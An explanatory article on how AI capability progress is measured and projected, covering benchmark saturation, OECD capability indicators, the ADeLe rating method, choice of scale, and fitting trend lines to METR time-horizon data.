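# Projecting rates of AI progress with expert and language-model assessors, and how reliable the projections are

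## What it means to project a rate of AI progress

A projection of AI progress is an estimate of how capable AI systems will be at some kind of work, based on how capable they are now and how fast they have been improving. It has four parts. The first is a capability domain, meaning one kind of ability, such as mathematics, software or physical manipulation. The second is the current level in that domain, on a stated scale, and the third is the progress rate, which is the change in level per unit of time. The fourth is either a future date or a threshold, meaning a level that matters to the person asking.

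With a date, the calculation gives a level:

level at time t = current level + rate × t

With a threshold, it gives a waiting time:

time to threshold = (threshold − current level) / rate

If AI systems are at level 3 on a five-level scale in some domain and gain half a level a year, they would cover the two levels to level 5 in 2 / 0.5 = 4 years. Small errors in the rate can change this projection considerably, and a lower rate changes it more than an equally higher one. At 0.4 levels a year the systems would take five years, while at 0.6 they would take three years and four months.

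*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same calculation to real systems. The paper combines the results of many tests into one scale of general capability and tracks frontier models on it. A frontier model is one that matched or beat all earlier models on the measure in question when it came out. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Three more years at that rate, to October 2028, would add 1.65 units. The 95% confidence interval on the rate is 0.45 to 0.67, so the three-year gain could be anywhere from 1.35 to 2 units even if the underlying pace does not change.

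A projection names its domain because a single scale for all of AI would hide differences between domains. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The model did so well in a contest to train a small language model quickly that METR saw signs of an above-trend gain in some skills useful for AI research. However, the model was still below expert level in open-ended research and conceptual argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, reports both findings.

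Some measures of AI grow exponentially, so it is natural to state their rate as a doubling time. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. At that probability, a model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The basic formula still works if the level is measured in doublings. Going from one hour to a 40-hour working week takes a little over five doublings, or just over three years at seven months per doubling.

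The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses a doubling time of seven months, taken from research published in 2025. It also gives METR's figures for software tasks, which rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. At that rate, going from one hour to a 40-hour week takes about 16 months, compared with three years at the seven-month rate. So even with a clear measure and a simple formula, a forecaster has to decide which part of the record to trust.

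### Why judgement comes into it

Most of the record comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near its maximum that it no longer shows progress. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A benchmark that saturates this quickly cannot support a trend line to 2030 by itself.

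*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the random error expected in that gap. By this measure, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation, including 42.9% of those less than two years old. The count depends heavily on how the random error is calculated. To stop the largest tests from dominating, the researchers treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its true number of questions, which makes the random error look bigger. When they used the true number, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, though the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed.

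A flat curve is also ambiguous. Akhtar and colleagues call it saturation when top scores bunch together near the highest attainable result, and stagnation when they bunch together lower down. A new kind of model may end stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues concede that the two are often hard to tell apart. The distinction matters for projecting a rate because a saturated test has little room left to show progress, while stagnation may mean that progress has really stalled.

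Benchmarks barely cover some domains. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and fellow economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2026) point out that much of the research on AI capabilities uses tasks with objective or standardised marking, such as mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions. Ordinary office work seldom has an answer key. The economists filled part of this gap by collecting more than 60,000 ratings of AI output from workers with experience of the tasks, but they too left out purely physical work.

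It is hard to tell from a benchmark why a score went up. OpenAI reported that in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, many of the tasks that models often failed had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also said that scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code was in a model's training data. METR had a similar worry about Mythos 5.1's success in the speed contest, because it thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model on very similar tasks. Even when a gain in ability is real, how long progress continues depends partly on its cause, which the past trend alone doesn't reveal. The Government Office for Science notes that much of the growth in time horizons may be due to equally rapid growth in computing power, in which case progress could slow if that growth slows.

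### The evidence and the assessors

People who judge a progress rate start from the observed trajectory, which is the record of how the best AI systems have scored in the domain over time. They also consider research trends, such as where effort and computing power are going and whether new methods are still improving results. A third factor is data scalability, meaning how readily developers can collect or generate more useful training data for the domain.

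Data scalability varies greatly between domains. A computer can check whether a program runs or, in parts of mathematics, whether an answer is correct, so a developer can produce practice problems and reliable feedback in bulk. The Government Office for Science contrasts such domains with specialised work tasks, where good datasets may be scarce, and with robotics, where a shortage of data is one of several obstacles. This difference alone may give two domains quite different prospects, even if they progressed at the same rate over the past two years.

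An assessor is the person or language model that weighs this evidence and gives a level or a rate. Human assessors are usually AI researchers or specialists in the domain, sometimes joined by superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. A language model can rate hundreds of tasks in an afternoon and answer the same question repeatedly. It also has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which it has seen little or no training data. For Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives a cutoff of June 2026. If it were asked in December 2026 about the current level of AI in some domain and had no search tool, it would describe the frontier as it was about six months earlier.

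### Who uses projections

Governments use projections of AI progress to write scenarios, detailed accounts of possible futures against which officials can test a policy. Britain's Government Office for Science published five in June 2026. They are based on three capability trajectories to 2030, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, and each scenario has a capability score from 1 to 5. Even a score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Before publication, the health department used three of the five scenarios, all with advanced AI, to look for weak points in its plans. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation.

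Economists are interested in which work AI will be able to do. Mertens and colleagues found that models completed about 60% of text-based tasks lasting an hour and a half to a minimally acceptable standard in the second quarter of 2024, and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend persists, they calculate, success on most text-based job tasks will be between 88% and 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. This projection does not assume a constant yearly gain, since the measured 8 to 10 percentage points a year, continued from 70%, would pass 100% before the end of 2029. They also express the pace as a halving of the failure rate every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which means the yearly gains shrink as success approaches 100%.

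Other economists estimate exposure, the extent to which AI could do or speed up the tasks in a job. Some use a language model as the rater, as in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) and *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025). Exposure measures this potential but doesn't show whether AI replaces workers or helps them.

AI developers watch the rate of progress for signs that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into one index and compares each new model with a straight line fitted to the frontier before Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. Mythos Preview landed well above the line, and Mythos 5.1 is above it by a similar margin. The company concludes that the level jumped once, with no lasting change in the rate. That may well be right, but a single jump is hard to distinguish from a faster rate using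 only a few models over five months. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158 to 169 on the index, and its best estimate is only about one point above the previous leader's.

One of Anthropic's risk thresholds is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers. To judge whether Mythos 5.1 had reached it, the company relied less on the index than on the experience of staff who had used the model in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing them. It did not run the automated tests meant to detect this ability, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them.

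Safety researchers outside AI companies need projections because safeguards take time to build. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* for policymakers, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. A shortage of data or energy could slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it.

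### Projections and forecasts

A projection gives the level AI would reach if certain assumptions held, such as that the rate measured so far continues. The calculation can be sound even if nobody thinks the assumptions are likely. A forecast assigns a probability to an outcome, such as a 75% chance that AI will reach level 5 in some domain within four years.

Turning a projection into a forecast means putting odds on its assumptions. For the domain at level 3, an assessor might think there is a 60% chance that the rate stays at 0.5 levels a year, a 25% chance that it halves and a 15% chance that it doubles. Level 5 would then arrive after four, eight or two years respectively, so the chance of reaching it within four years is 60% plus 15%, or 75%. Defensible odds are hard to find, and two people who agree entirely on the projection can publish very different forecasts.

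The figures from Mertens and colleagues are a projection in this sense. They call it an upper-bound scenario because computing power, hardware and algorithms may all improve more slowly than they have so far. The Government Office for Science likewise says its scenarios are "not predictions" and declines to estimate how likely each one is.

Sarma and colleagues make a reasonable case for this approach, though it can look like dodging the question. They argue that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. Defence planners prepare for a plausible and serious contingency without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues would rather have forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how the path of AI would change under a different level of investment. Their argument is strongest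 where preparation is cheap compared with the harm. A department that can afford to prepare for only one of five futures still needs some idea of the odds. Bengio and colleagues use both the OECD's scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

A backtest can check either kind by giving a method only the data up to a past date and scoring it on what happened next. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its own method would have slightly underestimated the rate of progress if applied in September 2024. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a broader check in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used earlier generations of models to estimate the near-best score achievable with a given amount of training computation on each of six benchmarks, then compared later models with that limit. The error was below 2% on four of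 the six. In mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising, so the estimate from older models was too low for later ones.

When the assessor is a language model, a backtest must also use only outcomes from after the model's knowledge cutoff, because earlier ones may have been in its training data. If the cutoff is June 2026, a tester in December 2026 has about six months of outcomes to use.

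## Choosing the capability domains and the scale

Before measuring any rate, an assessor has to divide AI capability into domains and choose a unit of progress. A broad domain such as "reasoning" may average a fast-improving skill with a slow-improving one, while a narrow domain may have too few test results to show a trend. The unit matters at least as much, because the same results can look like a slowdown in one unit and an acceleration in another.

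An assessor could adopt either the OECD's scheme or ADeLe, which was built by a group of academic researchers. The OECD's scheme covers physical and mental abilities and relies on expert judgement. ADeLe covers only text but gets finer measurements from thousands of test questions.

### The OECD's nine indicators

The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators in 2025 as a trial version, so that policymakers could compare AI with human abilities. Each of the nine domains has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and at level 5 AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024:

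| Domain | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models have most level 3 features, despite weak analytical reasoning |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | They generalise from stored knowledge but don't learn through interaction |
| Creativity | 3 | The best systems find valuable and surprising solutions |
| Vision | 3 | Systems cope with modest changes in lighting and shape |
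| Problem solving | 2 | Planning software excels in narrow areas; language models are too brittle for level 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models have good social memory but limited perception |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | They monitor their own understanding but struggle with unfamiliar information |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms need highly controlled surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Robots can't reliably do multi-step tasks or work with people |

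The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* reports that a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts used results from tests and competitions where they could. They relied on judgement for social interaction and creativity, which have few formal tests, and for the upper levels of many scales, which have none.

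To reach a level, AI must reliably show most of the abilities described at that level. Under this rule, language models only just qualified for level 3 in language. The chapter on method gives a stricter rule, that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level. Read literally, this would put language at level 2. If AI advances half a level a year, the choice between "most" and "all" changes a projected date by two years.

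The experts arranged each scale so that past achievements fill the lower levels and unsolved problems fill the upper ones. The OECD acknowledges that this is why every domain scored 2 or 3. Two domains at level 3 may therefore be at very different distances from human ability. For example, the experts placed solving hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact, at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but placed the critical evaluation of knowledge, a closely related skill, at level 3 of the metacognition scale. Some scales also compare AI with average people and others with experts.

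The creativity rating poses another difficulty, because the OECD's example of a level 3 system is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, while it considers language models typical level 2 systems. Taken at face value, these ratings imply that the best rating in creativity did not change between 2017 and 2024, a period that includes the rise of ChatGPT. A projection of language models' creative ability would have to start from level 2.

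Rating in whole-number levels also makes the rate very rough. If a domain's rating rises from 3 to 4 over two years, the system may have moved from just below the boundary to just above it, or it may have gained almost two full levels. The true rate could be anything from nearly zero to nearly one level a year. The November 2024 ratings are a single reading, so they give no rate. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026.

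Even the number of domains is a choice. *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025), a summary of the OECD's longer technical report, lists ten indicators, including an extra one for consciousness.

### ADeLe: measuring ability from rated questions

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", starts from individual test questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 dimensions. Eleven are mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

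The method has five steps:

1. The researchers write a rubric for each dimension. Its levels run from 0, where a question doesn't need the ability at all, to "5 or above", with three example questions at each level.
2. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads a rubric and a question, reasons step by step and gives a whole number from 0 to 5. Across all questions and dimensions this produces 289,944 ratings.
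3. The model under test answers the questions, and a grader marks the answers.
4. To measure one ability, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other dimension has a higher level. For knowledge of natural science, this leaves about 3,800.
5. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

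The curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ability − level)))

where k sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It would be expected to answer about half the questions at level 4.3, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

Unlike an average score, this measure doesn't depend much on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that if they had included the 699 hardest questions hundreds of times, its average would have dropped below 40%, but its ability score would still have been 4.3. They also don't have to recalculate old scores when new models appear, which helps with tracking progress over years.

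Five people rated a sample of the questions to check GPT-4o's work. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), who published the study in *Nature* under the same title, report the agreement for every dimension, using an index that compares the raters' disagreement with what random ratings would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually consider 0.7 good. The five people averaged 0.83 among themselves. After they discussed their ratings and reached a consensus, GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied science to 0.94 for natural science and verbal expression. So GPT-4o applied the rubrics about as consistently as people did. The ratings could still be wrong, because the people and GPT-4o could share a mistaken idea of what makes a question hard for AI.

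A better test is whether the ratings predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the ratings and measured how often it ranked a correctly answered question above a wrongly answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictor scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question and 0.75 on entire benchmarks it had not seen, where a language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text scored 0.69. The ratings therefore carry information about difficulty, but for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the predictor's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks.

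More generally, ADeLe measures strong models poorly because it has few questions at level 5, the top of its scale. To make the fitted success curve fall, the researchers add an artificial point of zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight. Any ability estimate above 5 therefore depends partly on that assumption. The researchers propose a second rubric, running from 5 to 10, for the hardest questions. ADeLe also has no dimensions for vision or robotics, so a forecaster interested in physical work would need another framework.

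### Ordinal and interval scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one length is twice another.

Rates of progress depend on differences between levels, so they need at least an interval scale. The OECD describes its levels as ordered by difficulty and separated by qualitative differences, which makes them ordinal. This undermines the earlier four-year projection from level 3 to level 5. If going from level 4 to level 5 takes three times as much underlying progress as going from level 3 to level 4, then at a steady pace the step to level 4 takes two years and the step to level 5 takes six. The projection would then be four years too early, even though half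 a level a year was the correct rate for the past.

Zhou and colleagues say the abilities they measure lie on a ratio scale, which seems too strong. The levels come from written descriptions, and good agreement between raters doesn't show that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 4 to 5. The claim is strongest for the answering-time dimension, whose levels are proportional to the logarithm of the time a person needs. Each step multiplies the time by the same factor, so differences between levels have a clear meaning, but a task at level 4 doesn't take twice as long as one at level 2.

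Test scores look more like proper numbers, since 60% is exactly twice 30%. However, they measure the share of questions answered, and the same gain in that share can take very different amounts of improvement. Suppose a model family scores 50%, then 75%, then 90% on the same test, at equal intervals of time. The gains are 25 and then 15 percentage points, so progress seems to be slowing. Now convert each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

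- 50%: ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0
- 75%: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10
- 90%: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

The odds of success triple each period, from 1 to 3 to 9, which adds 1.10 to the log-odds each time, so progress looks steady. A third option is to count how often the failure rate halves, as the MIT economists did for office tasks. By this measure progress is speeding up, because the failure rate halves once in the first period, from 50% to 25%, and 1.32 times in the second, from 25% to 10%.

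| Unit | First gain | Second gain | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25 | 15 | Slowing |
| Log-odds | 1.10 | 1.10 | Steady |
| Halvings of the failure rate | 1.00 | 1.32 | Speeding up |

Log-odds are a reasonable default scale. If success follows the logistic curve that ADeLe uses, the log-odds of success equal k × (ability − level), so equal gains in log-odds on questions of the same difficulty are equal gains in ability. This holds only approximately for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. Because k also varies between benchmarks, a log-odds gain of 1.10 may not reflect the same gain in ability on two different tests.

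Log-odds are also very sensitive to small changes in score near the top of a test. Going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, more than 17 times as much as going from 50% to 51%. On a test of 100 questions, one wrong answer in the answer key can make that difference. It is safer to measure a rate from the middle of the range and then move to a harder test.

The choice between the two curved scales hardly affects the forecast of the next score. Repeating the last gain gives 96.4% on the log-odds scale and 96% on the failure-rate scale, while repeating it in percentage points gives an impossible 105%. A forecaster who wants only that score doesn't need to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating.

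### Does capability have a natural vertical axis?

Some critics argue that there is no correct scale for measuring AI capability, so questions such as "is progress accelerating?" have no definite answer. The table of gains above is the core of their case. Test results can show that one model is better than another, but any scale that keeps the models in the same order fits that ranking. Choosing the logistic curve sets the spacing between models, but that choice is a convention. If a forecaster used the normal distribution instead, which fits many tests about as well, the two gains in the example would be 0.67 and 0.61, a slight slowdown.

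Even with a perfect unit for test performance, answering mathematics questions well would not be the same as being good at mathematics. Benchmarks also change as models do, because their designers try to write questions that distinguish between current models. New benchmarks can therefore change the slope of a trend line even if the pace of progress stays the same.

Some measures of capability have units with a meaning outside the test. METR's time horizon, for example, is in hours of human work, which have a true zero and a market price. But a forecaster must still choose between a linear and a logarithmic axis. METR's time horizon for software tasks rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months. A straight line through those two points gains about half an hour a month and reaches a 40-hour week after another four and a half years, while steady doubling gets there in about five months. The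 measurements in between can show which projection fits better, but not whether capability itself grew exponentially. If capability were proportional to hours, each doubling would add as much as all earlier progress combined, which is hard to believe of a routine model update.

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. Suppose novices take twice as long as specialists on a task that takes a specialist one hour, and eight times as long on one that takes a specialist 16 hours. If a model advances from the first task to the second in a year, the task length doubles four times in specialist hours (from 1 to 16), or once every three months, and six times in novice hours (from 2 to 128), or once every two months. If this pattern continues on longer tasks, both units give the same date for any particular task, and the forecaster gets a wrong date only by combining a rate in novice hours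 with a threshold in specialist hours.

The other proposed solution is to use human anchors, which are points on a scale that people can recognise, such as the ability of a typical adult or of a specialist. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses the ADeLe method with a different set of 18 abilities. It sets the levels by an intuitive sense of how many people could meet each one, so that most adults would manage level 1 and only a small minority level 5.

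Anchors like these make a threshold easier to understand, but they don't space the scale evenly. If an ability follows a bell curve, rising from the 50th to the 84th percentile means passing 34% of people, while rising from the 84th to the 98th means passing only 14%, yet each is a gain of one standard deviation. The anchors also stop at the best human performance, which AI has already passed in some domains.

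The critics are right that claims about the size of an advance, or about acceleration, depend heavily on the chosen unit. Their argument applies less to a projected date for a specific threshold, such as completing a week-long software task. To project that date, a forecaster needs a scale on which past progress has been close to a straight line and the threshold has a known position. The scale doesn't have to measure capability in any deeper sense, and later results can show whether progress continued along the line. An ordinal scale such as the OECD's is still useful for describing the threshold, even though it can't be used to calculate the rate of progress.

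### One overall index or several domains

Scores in different domains tend to rise together, which suggests that one index might be enough. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined a leaderboard of language models on 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. Zhu also used the other results to predict scores on four benchmarks of professional and computer-based work. A single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models. Using three underlying factors instead raised this only to 81%.

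Other studies find the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares a popular intelligence index with six alternatives across 20 models and finds correlations from 0.75 to 0.97.

These figures support a single rate less strongly than they appear to. Scores correlate partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no fall. More importantly, correlation ignores the size of the gains. If scores in one domain go from 20 to 40 to 60 while scores in another go from 20 to 25 to 30, the two correlate perfectly, even though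 the first is rising four times as fast. A single index can therefore rank models very well and still give a poor rate for a particular domain.

The general pattern also has exceptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose method puts all models on one scale, acknowledges that a single number cannot fully describe them. It cites an analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. *AGC-Bench* (2026) finds a creativity factor across 83 models that remains after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge. I put little weight on that result because the paper's correlations can rest on as few as five models.

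Prunty and colleagues found that the performance of six AI systems varied more between abilities than between model families, which seems to favour separate domains. But they define the levels separately for each ability, so a 4 for working memory is not equivalent to a 4 for understanding other minds. Some of the variation between abilities may come from how the rubric writers set the levels.

A single index is better when the question concerns the general pace of language models, or when a text-based domain has too few results to show its own trend. In the second case, the forecaster can apply the overall rate to the domain and check it against whatever results exist there. A separate domain is worth the extra work when a decision depends on a threshold within it, or when it has far more or far less training data available than other domains.

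Physical abilities still need their own domains. The correlations above come almost entirely from tests that a model takes on a computer, so they aren't evidence that robots will improve as fast as chatbots. The distinction matters for work. The OECD (2026) has since matched its indicators to occupations, and it finds some jobs most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision.

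## Measuring the rate from past results

The usual way to measure a rate of progress is to plot the scores of record-setting models against their release dates and fit a straight line, whose slope is the rate. Most of the error comes from the choice of which scores to include and how far back to start.

### Fitting a line to dated scores

An assessor can turn an observed trajectory into a rate in six steps:

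1. Collect scores on one test for models with known release dates, ideally from a tester who ran every model in the same way.
2. Keep only the frontier models.
3. Convert the scores to the chosen scale, such as log-odds for a percentage or a logarithm for a time horizon.
4. Fit a straight line by least squares, the method that makes the squared vertical gaps between line and points as small as possible in total.
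5. Calculate a 95% interval for the slope.
6. Backtest the line by refitting it without the latest models and checking how well it predicts them.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. This small example uses seven of those models. The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes, so each increase of 1 means the horizon doubles.

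| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | METR's interval | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 | 1.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 | 5.91 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 | 6.92 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 58–170 | dropped |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 | 7.74 |
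| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 | 8.32 |

The trend line excludes Opus 4 because o3 already had a longer measured horizon. Their uncertainty intervals overlap so much that Opus 4 may really have been the better model. Selecting only record-setters tends to keep lucky scores and discard unlucky ones, which places the line slightly too high. This changes the line's slope only if luck affects scores more at one end of the period than at the other.

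A line through the six remaining models rises by 2.67 doublings a year, or one every 137 days, with a 95% interval of 106 to 192 days. METR used more models from the same period and calculated a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161.

An assessor who fitted the line to the first four frontier models just before GPT-5 came out would have found a doubling time of 144 days and predicted horizons of 151 minutes for GPT-5 and 254 minutes for Opus 4.5. The measured horizons were 214 and 320 minutes, so GPT-5 arrived about ten weeks ahead of the projection and Opus 4.5 about seven weeks ahead. This backtest isn't perfectly fair, because METR estimated all these horizons in January 2026, partly with tasks that it had not used in mid-2025.

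Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is not in the table, so it can be used to test the six-model line. The line predicts a horizon of 7.4 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The prediction falls inside that interval, but the interval is wide enough to include almost any reasonable forecast.

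### How METR measures a time horizon

The horizons in the table come from a method that Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks in software and machine learning, lasting from one second to 30 hours, and paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times. Each AI model then made about eight attempts at each task, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve, like ADeLe's, to its results:

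probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which METR later estimated at roughly 0.6 on average. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 35% of two-hour tasks and 65% of half-hour tasks, and it reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in their data, with horizons four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%.

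The 12 frontier models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019 with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days (about seven months). The researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times on randomly resampled tasks and attempts and got an interval of 166 to 240 days. At 80% success, the doubling time was 204 days.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fit the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR sees no sign of a slowdown that would justify an S-curve. The early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can move its estimated ceiling enormously.

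The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. If a test happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon rises together and the doubling time stays about the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, also allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At seven months per doubling, an error of that size would move the forecast date for any threshold by more than eight months.

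Changing the tasks can also change the slope of the trend. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties.

METR also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without that assumption, fitting a flexible curve to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and was close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. In the worked example,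 the rise from 3.6 minutes to an hour covers nearly all of the range where difficulty barely rose, so the line overstates how much ability improved in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Rates in other domains

METR's tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applies the time-horizon idea to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's driver-assistance software. Most benchmark publishers release only an overall score for each model, which isn't enough to find both h and β. In those cases METR assumed that β was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the published score.

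| Domain | Frontier horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Contest mathematics alone (a mock American exam) | within that range | about 3 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40–100 times shorter | similar to software |
| Tesla self-driving | on a separate measure | about 20 months |

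METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use was about two years behind software but improving at a similar rate, so a large gap in level does not necessarily mean a gap in rate. Driving, the only case that did not rely on a benchmark, improved much more slowly. METR points out that benchmark tasks take little effort to run and mark, which makes them easy to train on, and that designers may favour domains where they expect progress soon. The faster rates in the table may partly reflect this selection.

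Some inputs are rough. For the mathematics exam, a METR researcher estimated how long each question should take. The assumed β can also distort the measured growth rate. On a competitive programming benchmark where METR could measure β, it was much higher than 0.6, and assuming 0.6 made the horizon appear to grow faster than it did.

For some work, task length is a poor measure of difficulty. The length of a video hardly affects whether a model answers questions about it correctly, probably because a longer video does not require more steps of reasoning. Price was also a poor measure on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. METR left out benchmarks on which doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most models, and recommends reporting a plain percentage when length is a poor guide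 to difficulty.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Overlapping benchmarks can together show a trend even if none of them lasts long enough to show one alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Google DeepMind and the research institute Epoch AI, uses this idea to build an index. The index uses the same logistic curve as ADeLe, but for whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A computer finds the values that best reproduce 1,324 published scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so the researchers set both using an old common-sense test called WinoGrande.

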